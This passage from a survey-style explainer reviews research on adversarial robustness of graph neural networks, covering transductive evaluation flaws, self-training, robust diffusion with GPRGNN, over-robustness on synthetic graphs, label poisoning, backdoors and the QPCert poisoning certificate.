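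These tests were transductive, so the test papers and their true links were in the graph during training. Gosch and colleagues list eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs, all of which used this setting.

### A perfect defence that learns nothing

Suppose an operator saves a copy of the training graph. Whenever someone submits an altered graph, the program discards it and runs the model on the saved copy, so no edge change can affect the predictions.

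Gosch and colleagues turn this trick into two propositions. Let $E_{\text{clean}}(f)$ be the error rate of a model $f$ on the test nodes of the clean graph, $E_{\text{adv}}(f)$ its error rate on the worst graph within the budget, and $\tilde{f}$ the same model with the saved copy attached. The first proposition is that, in transductive learning, every GNN satisfies

$$E_{\text{clean}}(f) = E_{\text{clean}}(\tilde{f}) = E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f})$$

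The saved copy therefore makes any GNN perfectly robust at no cost in accuracy.

The second proposition is that this trick is an optimal solution to the min-max problem, measured in test errors. The attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so a model's worst-case error is at least its clean error. If the lowest clean error that any weights can achieve is 18%, no weights can have a worst-case error below 18%. The model that achieves 18% on the clean graph has a worst-case error of exactly 18% when the saved copy is attached. Adversarial training cannot do better, although the saved copy contains no information about what makes a prediction robust.

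Neither proposition holds in inductive learning, where the test nodes join after training and the goal is a low average error over all the graphs that might result. The saved copy contains no links for a new account, so a program that loads the copy leaves that account without neighbours. If the program instead keeps the new account's links as they arrive, it also keeps any that an attacker has added. The program can still use the copy to restore links between old accounts. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) note that memorisation easily reverses changes between two training nodes, and their attack concentrates on edges with at least one end among the nodes under attack.

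If genuine links never change, the operator should use the saved copy as a defence and has no need for a robust model. But accounts on a social platform form genuine links every day, and using the saved copy would discard these along with the spammer's. Gosch and colleagues argue that evasion attacks matter most when the data changes naturally and some of the changes may be malicious. A model then has to resist the malicious changes and still make use of the genuine ones.

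Researchers studying attacks that add nodes had already seen part of the problem. It was why the Graph Robustness Benchmark used inductive tests, and *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* argued in 2022 that a model facing changes at test time must learn inductively.

### Self-training and leaked answers

None of the earlier models contained a saved copy of the graph. They could memorise it indirectly through self-training, a common way to use unlabelled nodes:

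1. Train a first model on the labelled nodes.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabelled node on the clean graph. These predictions are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new model on all the nodes, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.

Cora has 2,708 papers, of which 140 are labelled. The pseudo-labels cover the other 2,568, including every test paper, so the second model trains on the predictions the first model made for the test papers on the clean graph. If it memorizes those predictions, an attack on the edges does little harm.

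To separate the two effects, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training and with both. For adversarial training they used a projected gradient attack on 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. The pattern was the same for other GNNs, on Citeseer, and when the attack used in training was limited to 5% of the edges.

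### GPRGNN: learning how far to look

A GCN has limited ability to adapt to an attack, because the graph determines how much weight each neighbour receives. Gosch and colleagues therefore turned to GPRGNN, a model that Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*, had designed for graphs with either homophily or heterophily. An ordinary neural network first turns each node's features into a row of class scores, $H = f_\theta(X)$. The model then combines the scores of nodes at different distances:

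$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat{A}^k H$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the weighted adjacency matrix of a GCN, and a softmax function turns $Z$ into probabilities. The model learns each coefficient $\gamma_k$, which weights information that has travelled $k$ steps. Gosch and colleagues used $K = 10$. They call the result of adversarial training with such a model "robust diffusion".

If only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model ignores the graph. APPNP, an earlier GNN, is a special case with fixed coefficients, which start at 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081 in these experiments. GPRGNN's coefficients can also be negative. If they are all positive, the model smooths out differences between neighbours, which suits homophilic graphs. On Texas, a heterophilic graph of university web pages, Chien and colleagues found coefficients that alternated between positive and negative, which preserves these differences.

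The spammer's account from the earlier example has a score of 0.2, and its average over the neighbourhood falls from 0.4 to −0.05 when it adds one edge. A model that uses only this average changes its prediction. With $\gamma_0 = 0.6$ and $\gamma_1 = 0.4$, and the plain average in place of $\hat{A}$, the score after the attack is

$$0.6(0.2) + 0.4(-0.05) = 0.10,$$

so the account stays in class A. Adversarial training can find such a balance if the features carry enough information.

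In the transductive setting, the same flexibility lets GPRGNN memorise. Gosch and colleagues trained it on Cora with pseudo-labels, against an attacker who could change as many edges as the graph contains. The strongest attack with that budget lowered its accuracy only from 82.0% on the clean graph to 80.6%. On Citeseer, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 71.0%. A GCN trained in the same way lost accuracy rapidly.

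GPRGNN had learned to behave like a model that ignores the graph and has memorised the pseudo-label for each node's features. In earlier tests on Cora, models that ignored the graph were only 55% to 62% accurate, so a model that had learned general rules from the features would be very unlikely to reach 82%. The experiment shows that the flaw can produce almost perfect robustness in practice, but not that earlier models had memorised pseudo-labels to the same extent.

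### LR-BCD: a limit for each node

The attacks used in earlier adversarial training limited the number of changes to the whole graph but not to individual nodes. A 5% budget on Cora-ML is given as 798 changes, which appears to count each edge twice, since 5% of the graph's 7,981 edges is 399. Even 399 changes are 70 times the average degree of 5.68. When Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN with larger budgets, many of the misclassified nodes had gained more adversarial edges than they had original neighbours. Training a model to give such nodes their original class may do harm, because that class may no longer be right.

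Their attack, LR-BCD, adds local limits to PR-BCD, which searches random blocks of edges. A node with $d$ neighbours can have at most $d/2$ edge changes, rounded down, or $d/4$ on ogbn-arxiv. Finding the nearest set of edge weights that satisfies all the limits is hard, so LR-BCD greedily goes down a list of candidate edges sorted by weight, accepting an edge only if it fits within the total budget and the budgets of both its endpoints.

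Suppose the total budget is two changes, and the best candidates in order are a–b, a–c and b–d. Node a has two neighbours and a local limit of one change, while b and d have four neighbours each and a limit of two. LR-BCD accepts a–b, skips a–c because a has reached its limit, and accepts b–d. Without local limits, the attack would have used both changes on node a.

The greedy rule seems to weaken the attack only slightly, since LR-BCD with unlimited local budgets was about as strong as PR-BCD. Limiting the local budgets does weaken the attack, partly because rounding down gives a node with one neighbour a budget of zero. Such nodes would otherwise be among the easiest to attack directly, but under LR-BCD the attacker can affect them only by changing other parts of the graph.

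### Results on nodes the model has not seen

For the inductive tests, Gosch and colleagues removed the validation and test nodes from the training graph. On most graphs they labelled 20 nodes per class for training and set aside 10% of all nodes for testing. They still used self-training, which no longer reveals anything about the test nodes. The attacker had full access to each model, and adversarial training used a budget of 20%.

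The budget is a percentage of half the total degree of the test nodes. On Citeseer, a 25% budget allows roughly 90 edge changes for about 210 test nodes. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer, averaged over three splits.

| Model and training | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard | 72.0% | 54.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| GCN, self-training | 73.1% | 61.1% | 54.5% | 45.5% |
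| GCN, adversarial with LR-BCD | 71.8% | 62.5% | 56.2% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median, standard | 72.9% | 64.2% | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| GPRGNN, standard | 74.2% | 58.9% | 50.8% | 45.9% |
| GPRGNN, self-training | 73.7% | 67.9% | 63.7% | 57.6% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with LR-BCD | 73.7% | 70.4% | 70.1% | 60.9% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with PR-BCD | 72.6% | 69.7% | 68.5% | 64.3% |

Under the LR-BCD attack with a budget of 25%, the standard GCN lost almost 27 percentage points of accuracy, while GPRGNN with adversarial training lost fewer than 4. The adversarially trained GPRGNN also beat the Soft Median, one of the few defences that had kept an advantage in the adaptive tests of 2022.

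Self-training still accounts for much of the improvement. At this budget, it raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 50.8% to 63.7%, and adversarial training added another 6.4 points, about a third of the total gain. For the GCN, adversarial training added less than 2 points. So the method needs both a flexible model and extra labelled examples, even if the labels are guesses. The adversarially trained results have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, which are too large to settle smaller comparisons, such as which of the two training attacks is better.

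The next table compares a standard GCN with an adversarially trained GPRGNN on other graphs. Both models are attacked with LR-BCD at a budget of 25%, and GPRGNN was trained against the same attack. WikiCS consists of Wikipedia articles on computer science, and Squirrel is a heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages.

| Graph | GCN, clean | GCN, attacked | GPRGNN, clean | GPRGNN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
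| Cora | 79.9% | 47.9% | 82.4% | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 48.5% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 52.8% | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| WikiCS | 74.6% | 35.4% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 15.8% | 37.8% | 33.8% |

Squirrel was the only dataset on which the more robust model lost several points of clean accuracy. The tables for the small graphs don't include a graph-blind model trained on the same pseudo-labels. Comparing against one would show how much of the remaining 70% to 75% accuracy on the citation graphs depends on edges.

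### Training without local limits

The choice of attack during training changes how much the model uses the graph. When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN with PR-BCD, which has no local limits, the coefficients $\gamma_0$, $\gamma_2$ and, to a lesser extent, $\gamma_4$ dominated on all four citation graphs, while those for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Information that travels two steps can go to a neighbour and back, so even-numbered steps carry much of a node's own information. When the attack had local limits, the model used more of the coefficients.

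They also trained both versions on Karate Club, a small social network, and plotted the matrix $\sum_k \gamma_k \hat{A}^k$, whose entries give each member's influence on every other member's prediction. The model trained without local limits made almost no use of the links between members, while the model trained with local limits still used them. This is probably because an attacker without local limits can replace a node's whole neighbourhood during training, so the safest response is to stop relying on neighbours.

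On the larger graphs, however, the model trained with PR-BCD did not completely ignore the edges. A PR-BCD attack with a budget of 25% lowered its accuracy from 72.6% to 64.3% on Citeseer and from 79.9% to 66.3% on Cora, whereas a model that ignored the edges would have lost no accuracy. Two steps along the edges can also lead from a node to its neighbour's other neighbours, which often share the node's class in a citation graph.

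### Certified accuracy

Gosch and colleagues also certified their models with randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on noisy copies of the graph. The noise deleted each edge with probability 0.6 and added each missing edge with probability 0.01. They drew 100,000 samples, and the resulting certificates hold with 95% confidence. The table shows certified accuracy on Citeseer.

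| Model and training | No changes | Any 3 additions | Any 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, standard | 38.3% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| GPRGNN, standard | 56.2% | 44.1% | 46.1% |
| Soft Median, standard | 63.5% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with LR-BCD | 72.3% | 69.1% | 69.8% |
| GPRGNN, adversarial with PR-BCD | 71.2% | 70.7% | 70.7% |

The first column explains much of the difference. This noise gives every node about 21 random neighbours, and the standard GCN is only 38.3% accurate under it even without an attack. Adversarial training makes GPRGNN tolerate the noise, which makes strong certificates possible. In the last row, certifying three additions lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point, as one would expect of a model that relies little on individual edges. The certificates are valid, but they do not show whether a model uses edges safely or hardly uses them at all.

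### Costs, and results on a large graph

Adversarial training is slow because every round includes an attack. On ogbn-arxiv, a round with LR-BCD takes about 10 seconds, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds would take more than eight hours. The training needs less than 20 gigabytes of memory.

Adversarial training had a small and uneven benefit on ogbn-arxiv. Against LR-BCD with a budget of 5%, training with LR-BCD raised GPRGNN's accuracy from 54.6% to 55.9% but lowered its accuracy on the clean graph by one point. Against PR-BCD with a budget of 10%, training with LR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's accuracy from 50.3% to 48.4%, and training with PR-BCD lowered it to 44.4%. In the same test, APPNP gained 3.5 points from training with LR-BCD. All of ogbn-arxiv's training nodes have labels, so self-training did not add to the gains.

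Gosch and colleagues describe the result more favourably. With a training budget of 10%, an attacker needed twice as many edge changes to push GPRGNN's accuracy below the graph-blind baseline. Both descriptions can be true. Accuracy falls slowly once an attacker has changed a few per cent of the edges, so a gain of one or two points near the baseline can correspond to many extra changes.

### Later tests and a rival approach

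Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, trained GPRGNN adversarially on Cora in the same inductive setting. Under PR-BCD with a budget of 25%, accuracy rose from 49.4% with standard training to 61.1%, a gain of 11.7 points, compared with the 14.3 that Gosch and colleagues had reported. With a budget of 50%, accuracy was 48.5%, compared with 36.8% for self-training alone. A GCN again gained nothing from adversarial training beyond the effect of self-training. The advantage of flexible models may extend beyond GPRGNN, since *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) found that adversarial training could make graph transformers significantly more robust than classic GNNs.

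Lee and Park argue that adversarial training trains one model for two conflicting goals. They split its loss into one part for nodes near an edge change and another for all other nodes, and a larger training budget gives the first part more weight. The split alone does not prove that the goals conflict. In their experiment, GPRGNN's clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower with adversarial training than with self-training, but this difference is within the margin of error.

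Their alternative is to train a separate model, GPR-GAE, to repair the graph. It is trained on graphs with many random edges added, some real ones hidden and the rest given random weights, and it learns to distinguish real edges from added ones. At test time it adjusts the edge weights up to five times before an ordinary GNN classifies the nodes. With this repair step, a standard GPRGNN was 81.6% accurate on the clean graph and 64.2% accurate under PR-BCD with a budget of 50%, nearly 16 points better than with adversarial training. The attacker knew about the repair step but had to compute gradients through several rounds of it. Testing the defense against a gradient-free search would be valuable, particularly because Akhondzadeh and colleagues found that such a search beats PR-BCD and LR-BCD on adversarially trained models too, and that training against it adds little robustness.

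Adversarial training does not protect against poisoning, and Gosch and colleagues tested only changes to edges. There is also no general way to choose the local limits. Half a node's degree worked well on most of their graphs, but they leave the choice to experts in each application, because the right limit depends on how many edges can change before a node's correct class changes.

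## 2023: Edge changes that alter the correct answer

A person can see that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but nobody can check a node in a large graph by looking at it. If an account that mostly followed spammers now mostly follows genuine users, the best guess about that account may have changed, and a model that changes its answer may be right to do so. In most of the work described so far, the changed answer would still count as a successful attack, because a node is assumed to keep its class as long as the changes stay within the budget.

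In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption that edge changes within an attack's budget leave the correct answer unchanged. They used artificial graphs, for which they could calculate the correct answer. Common budgets often allowed enough changes to alter it, and GNNs then frequently still gave the old answer, a fault the researchers call over-robustness.

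### Why preserving degrees is not enough

Nettack's test for unnoticeable changes depends only on node degrees. Suppose one edge joins two spam accounts, a and b, and another joins two genuine accounts, c and d. An attacker replaces a–b and c–d with a–d and c–b. Every account still has the same number of links, but both links now join a spam account to a genuine one. Gosch and colleagues point out that repeating this swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one without changing any degree, so the test statistic would be exactly zero.

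The test also made little difference in practice. Gosch and colleagues ran Nettack with and without it on artificial graphs with power-law degrees, and measured almost the same over-robustness.

Later work found similar weaknesses in other statistical tests. In *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined four tests. Two of them compare degrees, one compares clustering, and one compares the similarity of neighbours. On Cora, they used the projected gradient attack to collect four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed, then picked the ones that disturbed a given test least. This lowered the tests' scores by 64% to 100% and weakened the attack by at most two percentage points. An attacker who chose edges this way could change more than 10% of the edges before any test gave a significant result at the usual 5% level. Nettack's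 threshold is much stricter, so this last finding does not directly apply to it.

Whether an attack is noticeable does not show whether the correct class has changed. Jo and colleagues propose a better detector, a model that learns to distinguish added edges from original ones, but it does not show whether the class has changed either.

### A graph with known correct answers

Gosch and colleagues generated their graphs with a contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which Deshpande, Montanari and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Stochastic Block Models*, had introduced to study how links and features together reveal hidden groups. It adds nodes one at a time:

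1. Toss a fair coin to decide whether the node belongs to class A or class B.
2. Draw its features from a bell-shaped distribution centred on a point that depends on the class.
3. Link it to each existing node with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they do not.

Gosch and colleagues used 1,000 nodes with 21 features each. They set $p$ to 0.63% and $q$ to 0.15%, which gives the average node about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora. The parameter $K$ is the distance between the two class centres, in standard deviations of the features. At $K = 0.1$ the features are nearly useless, and at $K = 5$ they almost always reveal the class.

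Gosch and colleagues knew the rules that produced the graph, so they could calculate the probability of each class for a new node from its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. The Bayes classifier picks the more probable class, and no other classifier can make fewer errors on average. They therefore treated its choice as the correct answer, both before and after an attack.

For classes of equal size, the calculation comes down to

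$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{B})} = Kz + w\,(a - b), \qquad w = \ln \frac{p\,(1 - q)}{q\,(1 - p)} \approx 1.44$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class, and $z$ is the node's position on the line through the two class centres, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint towards A. Every link to a class B node shifts the result towards B by 1.44, whatever that node's features are. Deleting a link to a class A node has the same effect.

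### Adversarial and over-robust examples

The definitions compare a model $f$ with the reference classifier $g$ at one node. All three conditions in a column must hold.

| | Adversarial example | Over-robust example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $f$ and $g$ agree | $f$ and $g$ agree |
| Answer of $g$ after the change | Same as before | Different |
| Answer of $f$ after the change | Different | Same as before |

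The first condition excludes nodes that the model already gets wrong, which count as ordinary errors. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) had defined adversarial examples this way for separate inputs such as images. Gosch and colleagues extended the definition to graphs and added the second column.

In a graph with $K = 1$, a node has three neighbours, two in class A (spam) and one in class B (genuine). Its features lie at the centre of class A, so $z = 0.5$. An attacker adds links from the node to genuine accounts.

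| Links added | $Kz + w(a - b)$ | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 + 1.44 = 1.94 | 87% |
| 1 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.50 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.5 − 1.44 = −0.94 | 28% |

After one new link, spam is still the more probable class. If a GCN switches to "genuine", the altered graph is an adversarial example. After two new links, "genuine" is more probable, and if the GCN still predicts "spam", the graph is an over-robust example. The ideal model would switch at the second link. A conventional test would count this switch as a successful attack, and would give a perfect score to a model that ignores the graph and so never switches.

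Researchers had already seen the same fault in image classifiers, where people can supply the correct answers. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87%. The researchers altered digits within the certified limits so that people would read them differently. The model agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificates correctly guaranteed that the model's answers would stay the same, even when the alterations had made those answers wrong.

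### How often the correct class changes

Gosch and colleagues linked each new node to nodes of the other class and checked whether this changed the Bayes classifier's prediction. The table shows the share of nodes whose prediction changed and the classifier's accuracy on the clean graph.

| $K$ | Accuracy, features only | Accuracy with links | 1 change | 3 changes | Changes equal to degree | Degree plus 2 |
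|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 55.4% | 99.4% |
| 2.0 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 39.6% | 80.5% |
| 3.0 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 21.9% | 51.7% |
| 5.0 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 3.2% | 9.1% |

At $K = 1.0$, three changes altered the most probable class of 46.8% of nodes. A model whose predictions stayed the same under every set of three changes would therefore be wrong about nearly half of these altered graphs. Two changes, or half the links of a node with four neighbours, altered the most probable class of 25.7% of nodes.

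The last column uses the budget from the original Nettack experiments, which allows $d + 2$ edge changes for a node with $d$ neighbours. At most $d$ of those neighbours are in the node's own class, so after $d + 2$ new links to the other class, that class leads by at least two neighbours. This lead adds at least 2.87 in favour of the other class in the formula. At $K = 1.0$, a typical node's features contribute only 0.5 towards its own class, with a standard deviation of 1. The figures are so high because fewer than one node in a hundred has features strong enough to outweigh the links.

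At $K = 5$ the problem almost disappears, because the features alone are enough to determine the class. But the edges then add only half a percentage point of accuracy, so there is little reason to use a GNN. The more a graph helps with classification, the fewer edge changes it takes to alter the correct answer.

### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues counted how many edge changes a model withstands at each node, divided by the node's degree, and averaged over all nodes. They call this $R(f)$. They then counted again, including only changes that leave the reference classifier's answer the same, which gives $R(f, g)$. The over-robust share is

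$$R^{\text{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f, g)}{R(f)}$$

When up to three edge changes are allowed, a model that ignores the graph keeps the same prediction for the example node through all three. Only one of those changes leaves the correct class unchanged, so two thirds of the model's robustness at that node is over-robustness.

The main test used a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features most resemble its own. These neighbours barely change the average that a GCN computes, but the Bayes classifier gives them the same weight as any others. The table shows the results for $K = 0.5$ and a budget equal to the target's degree.

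| Model | Clean accuracy | Over-robust share, weak attack | Over-robust share, Nettack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-blind | 57.2% | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| GCN | 71.5% | 30.3% | 11.4% |
| GCN with label propagation | 86.1% | 20.9% | 3.6% |
| Label propagation alone | 89.2% | 13.7% | 5.4% |

Under the weak attack, about 30% of the GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness, not far below the graph-blind model's figure. The other five GNNs tested had similar figures. The GCN showed much less over-robustness under Nettack, because a strong attack usually makes a model fail before the correct class changes.

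#### Label propagation

Label propagation is an older method that classifies nodes by spreading the known labels along the edges. It repeats the step

$$F^{(t)} = \alpha\, D^{-1/2} A\, D^{-1/2} F^{(t-1)} + (1 - \alpha)\, Y$$

where $D$ contains the degrees, $F$ has one row of class scores per node, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of the neighbours. In its basic form, $Y$ contains a 1 for the class of each labelled node and zeros everywhere else. To combine the method with a GCN, Gosch and colleagues fill the rows of the unlabelled nodes with the GCN's predicted probabilities.

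Suppose the GCN gives the account in the example a 70% probability of spam even after the attacker has added two links. Two of its five neighbours now have the label "spam". With $\alpha = 0.7$, a plain average and a single step, its score for spam is

$$0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.49,$$

against 0.51 for "genuine", so the answer changes, as it should. After only one new link the score for spam would have been 0.56, and the answer would have stayed the same.

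At $K = 0.5$, adding label propagation cut the GCN's over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised its accuracy by almost 15 percentage points. A GCN uses labels during training, but when it classifies a new node it uses only the neighbours' features, which at $K = 0.5$ are weak evidence of their classes. The Bayes classifier uses the neighbours' labels directly, so much of the GCN's over-robustness in this experiment may come from missing information. The gain depends on having plenty of labels. Nearly every neighbour had one in this experiment, compared with only about one paper in twenty in the usual tests on Cora.

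### A theorem on accuracy and robustness

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) notes that many papers have argued for a fundamental conflict between robustness and accuracy. Such a conflict can easily arise under the usual definition of robustness. If two nearby inputs belong to different classes, a model must give them different answers to classify both correctly, and this difference counts as a weakness under that definition.

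Gosch and colleagues prove that the conflict disappears under their definitions for a single new node that joins a fully labelled graph. Let $L(f)$ be the probability that model $f$ misclassifies the node. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $L_{\text{over}}$ be the probabilities that some graph within the budget is an adversarial or an over-robust example for it. Consider a model that minimises

$$L(f) + \lambda\big(\lambda_1 L_{\text{adv}}(f, g) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{over}}(f, g)\big)$$

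for any weights that are not negative. The theorem says that this model is a Bayes classifier, so asking for robustness costs no accuracy. It assumes that the reference $g$ is itself a Bayes classifier, that the set of models to choose from contains one, and that exact ties between the classes have probability zero.

The proof uses the fact that a Bayes classifier has the lowest possible error and always agrees with $g$, so both of its robustness terms are zero. Any model that differs from it on more than a negligible share of graphs has a higher error, which the robustness terms cannot offset.

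Suggala and colleagues had proved a similar result for separate inputs, and the graph version follows their argument. They also noted that the trade-off returns if the reference classifier is not the best possible one, because accuracy and agreement with the reference then require different predictions. The theorem shows that an ideal model exists, but not that a GNN can represent it or that training will find it. Robustness alone is not enough either, because with two classes, a model that always gives the opposite answer to $g$ has no adversarial or over-robust examples. The definitions count only nodes on which the model and $g$ agree before the graph is changed.

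### Real graphs and the meaning of "correct"

No one knows the rules that generated Cora, so no one can compute a reference classifier for it, which Jo and colleagues raise as the main limitation of the approach. Gosch and colleagues instead looked for indirect signs of over-robustness. On Cora-ML, they linked test papers to papers of a single other class with similar features. The median paper with only one neighbour kept its predicted class after more than ten such links. Adding label propagation considerably reduced the highest numbers of links that predictions withstood and left accuracy about the same (86.7%, compared with 87.1%). Gosch and colleagues call over-robustness on real graphs a conjecture, which is fair, since a paper's own text might well outweigh ten misleading citations.

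In the artificial graphs, the "correct" class is the most probable one if every link arose naturally. But a spammer who follows two genuine users is still a spammer, and the platform's operator would want the model to keep its answer. An ideal detector that expected such tricks would give new links less weight than the Bayes classifier does. In the opposite case, an attacker takes over a genuine account and starts using it for spam. Gosch and colleagues suggest label propagation as a defence here, because an over-robust model would go on trusting the account. Robustness beyond the boundary is therefore a fault only when the changed links reflect a real change in the node.

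Some tasks avoid this difficulty because the correct answer can be computed from the graph itself, as in the 2018 experiments on counting disconnected pieces. In *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), Campi, Gosch and colleagues attacked two GNNs that count small patterns, such as triangles and four-node cycles, and recomputed the exact count after every edge change. Even when they allowed only changes that left the count the same, they could often make both models miscount four-node cycles, though rarely triangles. The graphs that caused these errors are genuine adversarial examples because the correct count was known.

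This affects model comparisons less than the 99.4% figure might suggest. On the artificial graphs, Gosch and colleagues ranked the models by conventional robustness and then by robustness to only those changes that preserve the correct class. The two rankings largely agreed under strong attacks, such as Nettack and a greedy relative of PR-BCD that attacks each model directly, except for models that were already close. They differed sharply under DICE, which here added random links between classes. Label propagation looked like the least robust method by a wide margin on the conventional measure, but when the features were weak ($K$ of 0.5 or less), it was the most robust on the second measure.

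## 2024–2026: Guarantees when the training graph is poisoned

The certificates described so far show that an attacker cannot change a fixed, trained model's prediction for a node. Robustness to poisoning is harder to prove because the attacker also influences the training of the model. Cora-ML has 3.9 million pairs of nodes, so an attacker who may add or delete three edges can choose among about $10^{19}$ training graphs. The proof must show that training on any of these graphs produces a model that assigns the node to the same class.

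Researchers have tried two approaches. One uses a mathematical description of very wide networks to work out what training would produce. The other trains many models on separate pieces of the data, so each change can affect only one or two of them.

### Label poisoning and backdoors

Metattack poisons the edges of a graph, but an attacker may also be able to corrupt the training labels. On a social platform, a spammer who volunteers as a moderator could mark a few spam accounts as genuine. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, measured the damage one wrong label can do. They cut Cora-ML down to 93 nodes in three classes, with 19 training labels and 55 test nodes, and tried every possible change to a single label. The worst change lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten splits. One label was more than 5% of the training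 labels, so we can't infer much from this result about the effect of a single wrong label in a larger dataset.

Lingam and colleagues also found that earlier papers had overstated the strength of their attacks, partly because the simulated defender never tuned the model's settings. Under a fairer test on Cora-ML, the strongest earlier attack did about nine percentage points less damage. The attacks Lingam and colleagues proposed were up to eight points stronger than that one. *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) still describes label poisoning as underexplored.

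In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern during training that later makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes the usual method. The attacker attaches a small group of nodes, the trigger, to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with the target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with the class, and after training the attacker can attach the trigger to any node. Nodes without it get their normal predictions, so an ordinary accuracy test does not detect the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2020) had applied the same idea to models that classify whole graphs. Zhang, Ma and Dai (2026), in *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, study clean-label backdoors, which leave the training labels unchanged.

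### QPCert: turning training into a list of conditions

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presented QPCert, the first certificate for GNNs against poisoned node features. The attacker controls some of the nodes and can move each one's features by a distance of at most $\delta$, but cannot change edges or labels. In the backdoor version, the attacker can also change the features of the node that the model will classify. The guarantee does not cover a trigger made of new nodes, because it adds edges.

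QPCert starts from the neural tangent kernel, a table that describes how training on one node affects the output for another:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\nabla_\theta f(i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(j)\big]$$

Here $f(i)$ is the network's output for node $i$, and the average is over the random initial weights $\theta$. If $Q_{ij}$ is large, a small training step on node $j$ changes the output for node $i$ a lot. In an ordinary network, these values change as the weights change, but they change less when the layers are wider. In an infinitely wide network, they stay fixed and determine the whole course of training.

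With a suitable loss, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, that uses $Q$ as its measure of similarity. For two classes, labelled $y_i = 1$ and $y_i = -1$, the SVM gives each of the $m$ labelled nodes a weight $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$. The score of a node $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}$$

and its sign is the predicted class. Suppose two labelled spam accounts have similarities of 2 and 1 to a new account, a genuine one has a similarity of 1.5, and all three weights are 1. The score is $2 + 1 - 1.5 = 1.5$, so the prediction is spam.

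Training an SVM means finding the best weights, and there is a simple test for whether a set of weights is the best. It uses the margin $y_i p_i$ of each labelled node:

- If the margin is above 1, the weight must be 0.
- If the margin is below 1, the weight must be $C$.
- If the margin is exactly 1, the weight can be anything from 0 to $C$.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions of the SVM. They replace the inner problem of the poisoning attack, so QPCert can look for altered data and weights that jointly satisfy the conditions instead of training a model on each altered graph. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each labelled node adds two yes-or-no variables to record which of the conditions applies. The program minimises the target's score in favour of its original class. If the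 minimum is positive, no permitted change can alter the prediction.

When the attacker changes features, $Q$ changes too, so the program contains products of two unknowns, $\alpha_j Q_{ij}$. QPCert computes a lower and an upper bound for every entry of $Q$ and lets the product take any value within those bounds. For example, if $\alpha_j$ is 2 and $Q_{ij}$ lies between 0.8 and 1.1, the product can be anything from 1.6 to 2.2. The bounds allow combinations that no real features could produce, so the certificate is valid but can miss some robust nodes. Gosch and colleagues compared the certificate with an actual attack and found that the gap was small for small $\delta$ and wider for large $\delta$.

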